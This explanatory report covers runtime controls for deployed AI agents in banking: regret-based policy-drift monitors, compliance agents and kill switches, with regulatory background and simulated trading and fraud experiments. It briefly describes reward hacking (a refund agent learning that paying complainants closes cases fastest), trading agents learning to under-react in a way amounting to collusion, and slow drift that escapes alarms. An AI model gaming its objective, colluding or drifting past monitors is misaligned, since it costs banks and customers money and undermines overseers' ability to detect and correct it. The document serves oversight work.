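# Policy-stability monitoring, compliance agents and kill switches for deployed AI agents

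## Why deployed AI agents need controls that work while they run

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. It may make trades, issue refunds, reply to customers or, more generally, make tool calls, which are requests to other software to look something up or do something. An organisation that deploys an agent has to know whether the agent still behaves as it did in testing, whether its actions keep to the rules, and how to stop it. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) require three controls for this, all of which operate while the agent runs: policy-stability monitoring, compliance agents and kill switches. The case for these controls rests on how agents differ from the automated systems that finance firms learned to govern earlier.

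### Fixed rules and learned decisions

For roughly two decades, firms have governed trading algorithms with rules engines, software that applies fixed limits before, during and after a trade. A typical rule rejects any order above a set size. A payment system might hold the first transfer to a new payee if it exceeds $1,000. An engineer can read such a rule in the code, and it produces the same result for the same input until somebody edits it.

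Developers of a trained system instead supply examples, or a numerical reward for good outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal weights until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so people learn what it is largely by feeding the system inputs and observing its outputs. Retraining the system on newer data can unintentionally change the rule.

That rule, whether a programmer wrote it or a training run produced it, is the agent's decision policy, which maps inputs to actions. Aldridge and Krawciw write it as π<sub>t</sub>, so π<sub>t</sub>(c) is the action the agent takes in period t when it faces costs c. The subscript allows the mapping to differ from one period to the next. For an agent built on a language model, the mapping usually assigns probabilities to possible actions, since the same request can produce a refund on one run and a clarifying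 question on the next.

A bank also has a written policy, its own rules on what the agent may do, such as requiring a supervisor's approval for refunds above a certain amount. The decision policy can depart from the written policy without anyone noticing. Aldridge and Krawciw call this the compliance-as-PDF problem, in which nothing in the agent's execution path enforces the written policy when the decision policy updates. In their fraud-screening example, a bank may have a target on file for how rarely it declines honest customers, while its model minimises a different mix of costs in which a wrongly declined customer counts for very little.

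The validated baseline is the behaviour that the organisation recorded when it tested and approved the agent. Policy drift is a change in the decision policy away from that baseline. Drift is not always harmful, and a trading agent that has drifted may even earn more for a while. An agent's output can also change without drift. If a billing error doubles the number of complaints, an agent with an unchanged decision policy will issue about twice as many refunds because its inputs have changed. A simple count of actions therefore cannot distinguish drift from a change in inputs.

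### A bank's refund agent

A hypothetical agent illustrates these distinctions. A bank builds it on a language model licensed from a vendor. When a customer writes in to dispute a charge, the agent reads the account, looks up the transaction and the bank's refund rules, and then pays a refund, declines, or hands the case to staff. It makes 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 5,000 are refunds averaging $60, so it pays out $300,000 a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about seven refunds every two minutes and $12,500 an hour.

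Suppose the vendor now releases a new version of the model that is slightly more likely to grant a refund when a complaint is vague. The same complaints come in, but the agent pays 5,500 refunds a day instead of 5,000. Each refund is for an ordinary amount and stays within every fixed limit. The bank loses an extra $30,000 a day, or almost $11 million over a year.

Aldridge and Krawciw regard rules engines as necessary for this reason, but insufficient. Fixed limits set the hard outer boundary on what an agent can do, but they do not detect changes in how it behaves inside that boundary. The same gap leaves room for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly might learn that paying the complainant is the fastest way to close one.

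### The assumption behind periodic validation

US banks have long managed the risk of faulty models through validation, an independent check that a model works as intended. For fifteen years, the standard text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It divided validation into three parts: a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of its outputs with what later happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes.

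Aldridge and Krawciw find in this regime a "static assumption" that a validated model produces consistent outputs for consistent inputs between validation cycles. They concede that the assumption is largely implicit, and their criticism is only partly fair to the 2011 text. It told banks to monitor a model from its first day of business use and to check its stability repeatedly. Only approved people could change the code, and every change had to be logged. When a bank adjusted a model to new data, its staff were to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with real outcomes.

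These provisions assume that a model changes in separate, visible steps and stays the same between them. Someone at the bank changes the model, or at least knows that someone else has, and people then decide whether the change is large enough to need a new validation. Agents fit this assumption poorly in several ways.

Retraining is the most familiar way a deployed system changes. Aldridge and Krawciw describe an imaginary hedge fund that retrains its trading signal every month on a growing body of data. The signal would change twelve times between annual reviews. The 2011 rule on material changes helps only if someone judges a given month's change to be material, and twelve small changes can add up to a large one.

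Vendor updates are harder to detect. The fund in the same example licenses an embedding model, which converts news text into numbers that the trading system can use. If the vendor upgrades the model, the fund's pattern of returns can shift without triggering an alert, because the data feed, the embedding model and the portfolio step each still work as specified. The 2011 text extended validation to vendors' products, but a bank cannot schedule a review of a change it has not heard about.

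Changing an agent's tools can alter its behaviour even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the bank's engineers replace the tool that retrieves a customer's past refunds, and the new one returns only the last thirty days. The refund agent will start to pay repeat claims that it used to refuse. A validated baseline therefore applies only to a particular combination of model version, instructions and tools, so the bank should record all three.

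Even an agent that nobody has changed may give different outputs for the same input, because language models commonly select words partly at random. The law firm Steptoe reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC, a US bank supervisor, now recognises that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour shifts through model updates, prompts or third parties' modifications.

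An agent's speed adds to the problem. Between two annual reviews, the refund agent would make 36.5 million tool calls and pay about 1.8 million refunds, worth roughly $110 million. A reviewer who found the drift at the end of that year would be too late to prevent any of the loss.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The agencies kept the three parts of validation but dropped the fixed schedule, so timing and frequency now depend on a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that they will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they may still act on violations of law or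 unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Elsewhere they exclude deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers neither a plain table of refund rules, which is too simple to count as a model, nor the refund agent that replaces it. It still covers a conventional statistical model that scores transactions for fraud.

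Banks are still responsible for controlling their agents despite the exclusion. In the same footnote, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the clarity and said that the old text predated generative AI and had created uncertainty about what regulators expected. A commentator in American Banker was less positive, saying that bankers would have to resolve many of their concerns about agents by themselves. The agencies had also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text.

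The OCC has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its bank examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic systems and uses the federal government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and to how much authority people have given the system, with little weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The refund agent ranks fairly high by this standard because it moves customers' money on its own. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), list payment agents among the uses that examiners may look at more closely. But the framework creates no new requirements, and neither it nor SR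 26-2 requires a bank to run any of the three controls.

### Where the three controls sit

Aldridge and Krawciw divide the governance of agents into four layers. The policy layer covers what the firm intends. Its staff review, approve and version the reward function, the formula that scores an agent's results in training, as strictly as they would any other risk policy. The engineering layer covers what the firm enforces on the running system. The composition layer covers the whole pipeline, including parts from vendors, because parts that each pass inspection can still fail together. The firm names one person who answers for the pipeline and logs the vendor's model version each time the model produces an output. The systemic layer covers the danger that competitors have trained similar agents on the same data and will all sell at once. The scheme is best read as a way of assigning work,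 because the evidence for it is synthetic simulations and three real cases, none of which compares firms that adopted the layers with firms that did not.

The three controls belong to the engineering layer:

- Policy-stability monitoring continuously measures whether the decision policy still matches its validated baseline.
- A compliance agent is software, built on rules or on a model, that checks another agent's actions against written policy and can block them or escalate them to a person.
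- A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent that halts its ability to act, with a defined trigger, scope and authority.

In the refund example, only monitoring is suited to catching the rise from 5,000 to 5,500 payments, because a compliance agent that checks payments one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Aldridge and Krawciw give monitoring a full mathematical treatment and the kill switch a trigger condition, but they do little more than name compliance agents. For agents that deal with customers, they add a fourth control to the same layer, the action ceiling, which limits how much an agent may do without human approval, per action or in total over a period. Refund authorisation is one of their examples.

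*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers. From lowest to highest, they are physical hardware, system software, AI frameworks, model architecture, training, observable behaviour, the model's internal workings, safety and alignment, interactions among several agents, and social governance. Perrier sorts controls by where they act in the technology, whereas Aldridge and Krawciw sort them by the task they set the firm, so their single engineering layer spans several of Perrier's. Policy-stability monitoring tracks observable behaviour (layer 6). A kill switch that ends the agent's process acts on system software (layer 2), though its trigger may be a signal from the model's internal workings (layer 7).

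Each arrangement makes some things clearer than the other does. Perrier stresses that a change low in the stack affects the layers above it, which is how a vendor's retraining at layer 5 leads to extra refunds at layer 6. The ten layers also show how little of the system the bank can reach. The vendor controls the architecture, the training and usually any access to the model's internals, so the bank has to rely mostly on measuring behaviour and on stopping the agent through the software around the model. The four layers are more useful to a manager dividing work between teams. They also group the three controls under one heading, so a firm can see if it has bought one and neglected the others.

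## Measuring policy drift from costs and decisions

To detect policy drift, a bank needs a measure that changes with the agent's decision policy and can be computed without seeing inside the model. Aldridge and Krawciw use regret, the loss from acting on an estimated cost instead of the realised one. Regret is small when an agent's decisions barely depend on costs, because knowing the costs better would change little. It rises if retraining makes the agent react strongly to costs, even when every trade stays within limits and profits do not fall.

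### Costs, decisions and regret

The cost vector c lists the cost per unit of each thing the agent can do. For a trading agent, it might hold the cost of trading one unit of each share. A fraud screen needs only one number per payment, the net cost of declining it. The decision z lists how much of each thing the agent does. From the set of permitted decisions, the decision rule π<sub>t</sub> picks the z that makes this total as small as possible:

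c · z + h<sub>t</sub>(z)

The product c · z multiplies each cost by the matching amount and adds up the results. The term h<sub>t</sub> is the rest of the agent's objective, such as a penalty for risk. The permitted decisions may be a continuous range, such as the size of a trade, or a choice between approving and declining.

An agent often has to act before it knows the cost. The reference cost ĉ is the forecast it acted on or, if there was no forecast, the average cost over a recent window. The realised cost c differs from the reference by Δ = c − ĉ. Regret is the amount by which the total for the decision that was best at ĉ exceeds the lowest total any permitted decision could have achieved, with both totals calculated at c. It is never negative. When the reference is the mean cost, average regret equals what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information.

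Suppose a trading agent minimises cz + z²/(2θ), where c is the cost and z is the agent's adjustment to a position. The best choice is z = −θc, so the agent trims the position when trading is expensive, and θ sets how sharply it does so. Let θ be 0.2, the reference cost 0 and the realised cost 1. The agent chooses z = 0 at the reference cost, for a total of 0. The best choice at the realised cost is z = −0.2, for a total of −0.2 + 0.04/0.4 = −0.1. Regret is the difference between the two totals, 0.1.

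The covariance term is the change in cost, 1, times the change in decision, −0.2, with the sign reversed. This gives 0.2, exactly twice the regret. If the agent were six times as reactive, with θ at 1.2, the regret and the covariance term would also be six times as large, at 0.6 and 1.2.

### Why the covariance is an upper bound

The link between the two quantities holds for every single decision:

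regret = −∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> Δ · [π<sub>t</sub>(ĉ + uΔ) − π<sub>t</sub>(ĉ)] du

Here u runs from 0 at the reference cost to 1 at the realised cost. The bracketed term is how much the best decision has changed by that point on the path.

Comparing two agents as the cost moves from ĉ to c in tiny steps shows why this works. One agent keeps its original decision, and the other chooses again at every step. A step of length du adds Δ · z du to each agent's total cost, where z is the decision that agent currently holds. Choosing again has no further first-order effect, because a small move away from an optimum barely changes the total cost. The gap between the two totals therefore grows at each step by the cost change times the difference between the two decisions, and at the end of the path it equals the regret.

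The agent that keeps choosing afresh only ever moves away from options whose costs have risen, so regret grows fastest at the end of the path. If it grew at that final rate throughout, it would reach −Δ · [π<sub>t</sub>(c) − π<sub>t</sub>(ĉ)], which is the covariance term, so regret can never exceed that term. On a graph of this growth rate, regret is the area under a rising curve, and the covariance term is the area of the rectangle around it. For an affine rule, meaning a linear function of the costs plus a constant, the curve is a straight line from zero, so regret is the area of a triangle and equals exactly half the covariance term.

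The argument from tiny steps assumes that decisions change smoothly, but a fraud screen switches abruptly from approving to declining. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) proves the identity without that assumption. The lowest achievable total is a concave function of the costs because it is the minimum of many straight lines, one for each permitted decision. The best decision at any cost is the slope of a line that touches this function there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Writing this inequality at two points on the path and adding the results shows that Δ · π<sub>t</sub> never increases along the path. The same inequalities bound the change in the lowest total above and below by sums of rectangle areas, and both sums converge to the integral as the rectangles narrow.

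With the mean cost μ as the reference, averaging over many realised costs turns the covariance term into an ordinary covariance. Writing c<sub>u</sub> = μ + u(c − μ) for a cost part of the way along its path:

average regret = −∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> Cov(c<sub>u</sub>, π(c<sub>u</sub>))/u du ≤ −Cov(c, π(c))

The minus signs appear because a cost-minimising agent does less of what costs more. Aldridge checked the results on seven classes of problem and eight cost distributions. The ratio of regret to covariance was 0.500 for both affine problems under every distribution. In a separate route-planning benchmark, the bound held in all 16 million scenarios.

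The factor of two is a recent correction. A version of *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) dated 29 September gave regret for affine rules as the whole covariance, because its definition left out the h term. *Optimizing Regret* (Aldridge, 2026) also builds on the older identity. A monitor using the older formula would double both its readings and its trigger level, so its alarms would come at the same times, but any loss it reported in dollars would be twice the true figure.

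### A fraud decision worked by hand

Aldridge and Krawciw use a cost matrix for a fraud screen's decisions. Approving a fraudulent payment costs 1, declining an honest customer costs 0.1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Compared with approving, declining therefore costs 0.1 more if the payment is honest and 1 less if it is fraudulent. If the model gives a fraud probability of p, the expected net cost of declining is 0.1 − 1.1p. The agent declines when this is negative, which happens when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

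Suppose the model assigns a fraud probability of 20% to a legitimate payment. The reference cost of declining is 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12, so the agent declines. The realised cost is 0.1, so Δ is 0.22. Along the path from −0.12 to 0.1, the best decision remains "decline" until the cost crosses zero, about 55% of the way. Over the other 45%, the best decision is to approve, which differs from the original decision by one decline. Regret is therefore 0.22 × 0.4545 = 0.1, the cost of a false decline. The covariance term is 0.22.

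The shortcut of halving the covariance term, which would have given 0.11, does not apply here because the objective has no h term. Aldridge proves that under such a purely linear objective, an affine rule must be constant, so no rule that responds to costs can be affine.

If the model had assigned the same honest customer a fraud probability of 50%, regret would still be 0.1, because the mistake costs the same, but the covariance term would rise to 0.55. The ratio of regret to the covariance term, ρ, would fall from 0.45 to 0.18. For false declines, a low ρ means that the model was confidently wrong.

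Over many decisions, ρ always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals one half for affine rules. It rises above one half when decisions react to small changes in cost and then level off, as they do once an agent hits a position limit. It falls below one half when decisions respond only to large changes or when errors are systematic. A value of one half does not prove that a rule is affine, however. In one of Aldridge's examples, a yes-or-no rule faces costs spread evenly between −2 and 1. Its regret is 1/6 and its covariance 1/3, so ρ is again exactly one half. (The September paper put the regret in this example at 1/2, through a sign error.)

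The same example illustrates the decision-stability margin, the largest fraction of the actual uncertainty that leaves decisions unaffected on average. The mean cost is −0.5, and the furthest cost is 1.5 away from it. No cost can cross zero and change the decision until a third of that uncertainty is present, so the margin is one third. This margin tightens the upper bound on regret to two thirds of the covariance.

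### From the identity to a monitor

Policy-stability monitoring tracks regret, or one of its relatives, over a moving window and compares it with the level in the validated baseline. How precisely a bank can do this depends on its access to the decision stage, the part of the agent that turns costs into actions. Replay access is the ability to re-run that stage on altered inputs without seeing its internal weights. Aldridge and Krawciw set out four estimators:

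| Estimator | What the bank needs | Queries to the decision stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius bound | Realised costs and the size of the largest permitted decision | None | Upper bound on regret |
| Passive covariance | Observed costs and decisions | None | Upper bound; twice regret if the rule is affine |
| Closed form | A known affine rule, such as the bank's own portfolio formula | None | Exact regret |
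| Integrated covariance | Replay access | About n(K + 1) for n decisions and K points on each path | Exact regret, ρ and an integrity check |

The radius bound is very loose. In the September paper, Aldridge found that it was four times the true regret on the smallest route-planning grid and almost eight times on the largest.

Algorithm 1 in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* combines the passive and replay estimators in one procedure:

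1. In each period, take the last W costs and decisions.
2. Compute their covariance and reverse its sign. This is the passive statistic, and half of it estimates regret if the rule is affine.
3. With replay access, re-run each decision at the reference cost and at K points on the path to the realised cost. Hold all the agent's other inputs at their original values.
4. At each point, multiply the cost gap Δ by the change in decision, reverse the sign and average over the window. The K averages form the covariance profile. Their weighted sum estimates regret, and dividing it by the covariance term gives ρ.
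5. Check that the profile never falls along the path and never exceeds the covariance term. If it does either, raise an integrity alarm.
6. Set the trigger at the statistic's average in a validated period plus k standard deviations. If the statistic is ρ, subtract them instead.
7. When the statistic crosses the trigger, raise a drift alarm and refer the agent for review of its objective.

With a window of 20 periods and 16 points per path, the replay version makes about 340 queries each period. This takes no less computation than the older method, which solves the decision problem again for each realised cost. But the older method gives only the size of the regret, not the profile, ρ or the integrity check.

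The integrity check tests whether the agent is minimising any fixed objective of the assumed form. An agent that bought more of a share as it became more expensive to trade would fail, but some agents that break the assumption will still pass. Suppose the cost of trading share A affects how much of share B an agent buys, but the cost of trading B doesn't affect how much of A it buys. A true optimiser with a smooth rule cannot behave this way, because the two cross-effects must be equal. If the effect is modest, however, the profile still rises steadily along every path, so the agent passes.

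A bank can always replay its own software, but it needs a vendor's permission to replay the vendor's decision stage. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a contractual right to query the logged version of the stage in a sandbox, an isolated copy with no effect on real accounts. The vendor would not have to reveal its weights. Contracts do not yet routinely grant this right.

Some firms can manage without it. The hedge fund in the earlier example licenses its embedding model but owns the step that turns predicted returns into a portfolio. If that step is affine, the fund can compute regret in each period from its own risk model and the forecast errors. A vendor update that worsened the predictions would then increase measured regret.

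### The trading experiment

Aldridge and Krawciw tested the monitor on an artificial trading agent over 500 periods. In each period they drew a random cost with a standard deviation of 1 and other inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent set its position to those other inputs minus θ times the cost, and a fixed limit kept the position between −1.5 and 1.5 throughout. They set θ to 0.2 for the first 299 periods and 1.2 from period 300, to simulate an agent that had learned to react to costs far more aggressively than approved.

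The experiment used a window of 20 periods, with the trigger set four standard deviations above the validated average. The trigger was calibrated on data up to period 200, and there were no false alarms over the next 100 periods in this single run. The experiment was then repeated with 30 random seeds.

| | With replay | Passive covariance, halved |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 0.107 | 0.128 |
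| Average after the change | 0.502 | 0.413 |
| Trigger level | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Periods to first alarm, single run | 7 | 55 |
| Average periods to first alarm, 30 runs | 5.5 | 16.3 |

Replay is faster because it compares each decision with what the same agent would have done at a different cost, with everything else unchanged, so the effects of the other inputs cancel out. In the passive statistic, those effects are noise that has to be averaged out, and the noise also raises the trigger. In the single run, the passive trigger (0.445) was higher than the average reading after the change (0.413), so the alarm could sound only when a chance fluctuation pushed the reading above the trigger, which took 55 periods.

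Replay is about three times as fast on average across the 30 runs, although it looks about eight times as fast in the single run. A bank negotiating for replay access should use the smaller figure. Replay is still worth having at that speed, particularly for agents that can lose a lot of money in ten periods.

Aldridge and Krawciw also tested 27 combinations of window, drift strength and trigger, with 30 runs of each. The replay monitor detected the change in all 810 runs and the passive monitor in 99.9% of them. Weaker drift took longer to detect. When θ rose only to 0.8, the replay monitor took 10.6 periods on average and the passive monitor took 30.9.

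The passive statistic can mislead when costs are correlated with the agent's other inputs. The experiment could not show this because its simulated costs were independent of those inputs. On a real trading desk, costs may be highest on the days when the agent has most reason to buy. With the experiment's starting values, a correlation of 0.4 between costs and other inputs would bring the passive covariance to zero while true regret stayed at 0.1. The passive statistic is a reliable upper bound only if the rest of the objective stays fixed or varies independently of costs.

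Drift can also make an agent less responsive. Aldridge and Krawciw cite simulated trading agents that learned to under-react to information, which amounted to collusion, and they recommend a two-sided trigger for firms worried about this. But with their settings, the lower trigger could not fire in the trading experiment, even if the agent stopped reacting to costs altogether. Its threshold, four standard deviations below the validated average, is about −0.04, and regret cannot be negative. A desk would need a longer window or a smaller k for the lower trigger.

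### False alarms over a year

Across the 30 runs, the replay monitor was above its trigger in 0.97% of the held-out periods, when nothing had changed. A normally distributed statistic would be above a four-standard-deviation trigger only about 0.003% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because regret here depends on squared costs, which gives its distribution a long upper tail, and because 200 periods of calibration data contain only about ten non-overlapping windows of 20 periods.

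If each period is a trading day, one stable agent would show a false alarm on about 2.4 days a year (0.0097 × 252). Fifty such agents would produce about 122 alarm days, nearly one for every two trading days. If the bank measured hourly around the clock, the yearly totals would be about 85 alarm hours for one agent and 4,250 for fifty. There would be fewer separate incidents, because consecutive windows share 19 of their 20 periods, so one false alarm can last several periods.

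Raising the trigger to five standard deviations cuts the rate to 0.27%, or about 34 alarm days a year across fifty agents that the bank checks daily, but average detection time rises from 5.5 to 8.3 periods. At three standard deviations, detection time falls to 4.3 periods, but the fifty agents produce almost 300 alarm days a year. The right setting depends on how many alarms the reviewers can investigate properly and how much damage an agent can do in three or four extra periods.

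More volatile costs can also cause false alarms. For an affine rule like the one in the experiment, average regret is half of θ times the variance of costs, so it rises with volatility even if the agent has not changed. A rise of about 60% in the standard deviation of costs would lift the validated agent's average regret to the trigger. Aldridge and Krawciw kept the variance constant and acknowledge that they did not test a change in it. A bank with replay access could avoid the problem by re-running the agent each period on the costs and other inputs saved at validation. Any change in regret would then have to come from the decision stage.

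### The fraud experiment

For their second test, Aldridge and Krawciw simulated 500 batches of 1,000 payments, about 4% of them fraudulent. The agent used the cost matrix from the worked example and estimated each payment's fraud probability with random error. Three in ten customers belonged to a segment that was unrelated to fraud but stood in for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. From batch 300, after a simulated retraining, the model wrongly treated membership of that segment as a sign of fraud. The researchers then adjusted the decision threshold to keep the overall decline rate unchanged, as banks commonly do after retraining.

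The agent declined 25% of honest customers in the segment, up from 11%, and 5% of honest customers outside it, down from 11%. In a batch of 1,000, that is about 40 more false declines in the segment and about 40 fewer outside it. The overall decline rate stayed at about 12.5%.

The window was 20 batches, and the trigger was three standard deviations below the validated average for ρ and three above it for the other measures.

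| Measure | Before the change | After the change | Trigger | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 13 batches |
| Covariance term | 0.0435 | 0.0464 | 0.0471 | 19 batches |
| Total regret | 0.0334 | 0.0346 | 0.0368 | None |
| Overall decline rate | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.130 | None |
| Fraud loss | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | 0.0258 | None |

Total regret hardly changed because the drift shifted false declines between groups without adding many, and the cost matrix gives a false decline only a tenth of the weight of a missed fraud. The ratio ρ fell because the model now gave falsely declined customers in the segment fraud probabilities well above the threshold, which increased the covariance term while the weight of each false decline stayed at 0.1.

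Inside the segment ρ fell from 0.77 to 0.58, while outside it ρ rose to 0.87. These opposite changes hid most of the effect. Regret and the covariance term are both sums over single payments, so after an alarm a bank can split them by any group to find where the change occurred. The alarm works even if the bank doesn't know the affected group in advance. A bank that already suspected this segment could just track the false-decline rate there, which more than doubled.

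The fraud monitor is less dependable than the trading one. Over 30 runs with the same settings, it detected every change, in 17.9 batches on average. When the false association with fraud was two thirds as strong, it detected 83% of changes and took 65 batches. At the original strength, raising the trigger to five standard deviations made it miss one change in five. Over the full grid of 810 runs, it detected 79% of changes. With a three-standard-deviation trigger, the false-alarm rate was 0.43% per batch. Aldridge and Krawciw accept the extra false alarms from this lower trigger because this kind of drift could expose a bank to liability for discrimination.

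The bank can't compute any of this until it learns which payments were fraudulent. It usually learns this from chargebacks, in which a customer disputes a payment and the card issuer reverses it, and these take weeks. If the bank processes one batch a day and waits 30 days for the results, an average detection time of 18 batches means the alarm would come 48 days after the retraining. By then, the agent would have wrongly declined nearly 2,000 extra customers in the segment. Aldridge and Krawciw would use a trigger based on the model's internal confidence during this delay, which is covered in the discussion of stop triggers.

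Waiting does not supply all the missing information, because a declined payment never goes through and so cannot be charged back. The simulation provided the true status of every payment, including declined ones, but a real bank would mostly see the outcomes of payments it had approved. The drift in this experiment consists almost entirely of false declines, which chargebacks cannot reveal. To find them, the bank would have to rely on customers' complaints, check a sample of declined payments by hand, or let through a small random sample of payments it would otherwise decline and accept some fraud.

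### Why the cost matrix must be reviewed first

The cost matrix determines both the agent's threshold and how heavily the monitor weighs each error. If the bank raised the cost of losing an honest customer's goodwill from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 0.5/1.5, or 33%, and the agent would decline far fewer people. Each false decline would also add five times as much to measured regret.

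Banks tend to measure these costs unevenly. A fraud loss appears on a statement as a dollar amount. The harm from a false decline is spread over lost future business and damaged reputation, and a bank may leave it out of the model's objective. A monitor that uses the same cost figures will then under-react to that harm. In the experiment, regret from false declines in the segment more than doubled, from 0.0108 to 0.0244 per payment, while the segment's total regret rose only from 0.0334 to 0.0381.

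Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want people outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy figures to approve both costs in the cost matrix, in writing, before the bank calibrates any trigger. These reviewers should also compare false-decline rates across groups that correlate with protected characteristics, and repeat the review at each retraining. The bank should keep the matrix's version history separate from the model's, so that reviewers can see when a change in the cost of a false decline has changed what the bank wants from the agent.

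### Where the measurement can mislead

Both experiments are synthetic, and the drift in each is a single abrupt step. Aldridge and Krawciw did not test gradual or intermittent drift, and they have not validated the monitor on production data. They compared the monitor only with simple aggregates and its own passive version, so the experiments do not establish whether it beats other ways of detecting change.

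Gradual drift could be a particular problem in fraud detection. Banks are advised to recalibrate fraud monitors often, because criminals change tactics within days or weeks. Each recalibration on recent data may include some of the agent's drift in the new baseline. An agent that changed slowly enough might never trigger an alarm, even after moving far from the behaviour the bank approved. Comparing the agent with the original validated baseline as well as the new one would reduce this risk.

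This kind of monitor measures only departure from the baseline, so it rates an agent as stable even if the agent was flawed from the start. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively. The error had probably existed since the chatbot's launch. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that a drift monitor calibrated on the chatbot's own behaviour would have missed it, and they conclude that the chatbot's objective needed a review before launch.

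The most restrictive premise is that decisions come from an optimiser whose objective is linear in costs. A portfolio formula satisfies it, and so does a fraud screen that compares an expected cost with zero. The bank's refund agent does not obviously satisfy it, because it does not use a cost vector to make decisions. If the bank could establish which claims were valid, it could price wrong refunds and wrong refusals and add up the cost of the agent's mistakes afterwards. But replay works by varying a cost input, so the bank has to compare the agent's behaviour with the baseline in other ways.

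## Detecting changed behaviour in language-model agents

The bank cannot apply the regret monitor directly to its refund agent, but it can compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour when it was approved. It must first decide which parts of that behaviour should stay the same.

### What should stay the same

A useful standard for unchanged behaviour is that the agent takes the same distribution of actions on comparable cases. If the approved agent paid 30% of vague complaints, today's agent should also pay about 30%. The strictest standard, identical output for identical input, is less useful because a language model that picks words partly at random fails it even when nothing has changed.

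A bank could instead require only that the rate of rule breaches stay constant. This is easy to explain to a supervisor, but it would miss the rise from 5,000 to 5,500 refunds a day, all of them within the limits.

Morgan (2026) defines stability as the ability to reproduce accountability. On this view, an organisation must be able to reconstruct the model version, data sources, rules and alarms behind any decision, whether or not the agent would decide the same way again. Morgan has not tested the idea on a working system. An agent with complete records could meet this standard while drifting badly, but a bank still needs such records to find the cause of a change.

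A change in the customer mix can look like drift. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 disputes a day. The agent pays 80% of the 4,000 that describe a clear error and 30% of the 6,000 that are vague, which makes 5,000 refunds. Two different events could raise the total to 5,500:

| | Clear disputes | Share paid | Vague disputes | Share paid | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4,000 | 80% | 6,000 | 30% | 5,000 |
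| Policy drift | 4,000 | 80% | 6,000 | 38.3% | 5,500 |
| Changed customer mix | 5,000 | 80% | 5,000 | 30% | 5,500 |

The decision policy has changed only in the middle row. To tell the two events apart, the bank has to sort disputes by type. It should not use the refund agent for this, because an update could change how the agent labels disputes as well as how it decides them.

Even real drift may be an improvement. A newer model might pay out on a larger share of vague complaints because it reads attached receipts correctly. Comparing distributions cannot show whether a change is an improvement, so staff have to review a sample of the decisions that changed. If they approve of the new behaviour, the bank can record it as a new validated baseline.

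### Allowing for ordinary randomness

To tell whether the agent has drifted, the bank first needs to know how much the agent's behaviour varies when nobody has changed anything. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this in their 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking the same version the same questions again, and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

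Suppose the refund agent reaches a different decision 7% of the time when it sees the same complaint again, and the bank replays 500 saved vague complaints. About 35 decisions will differ from the baseline by chance. Some will add refunds and others will remove them, so the total will typically change by only about six. A rise in the refund rate from 30% to 38.3% would add about 42 refunds. The bank should therefore track the net change in refunds as well as the number of decisions that differ.

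Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time, reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. It also doesn't guarantee that the vendor is still running the same model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures the baseline variation by running each prompt 20 or 30 times on two unchanged models, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. It repeats some prompts exactly, rewords others slightly, and feeds some earlier answers back to the model. A bank could run the same tests on its own disputes before approving an agent.

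### Matching the method to the cause

Four methods are available. The bank can replay fixed test tasks, compare the distribution of live actions with the baseline, run a sequential test that updates after every action, or log the version of each component at every call. They work well on different causes:

| Cause of the change | Suitable methods | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Version log; replay of fixed tasks | The vendor keeps the same version name |
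| The bank changes a prompt or tool | Log of prompt and tool versions; replay through the live tools | Replays use recorded tool responses |
| The agent accumulates memory | Replay with long saved histories; comparison of early and late actions in a session | Every replay starts from a fresh session |
| Customers' requests change | Comparison of live actions, sorted by type of dispute | Replays show no change, because the decision policy is the same |
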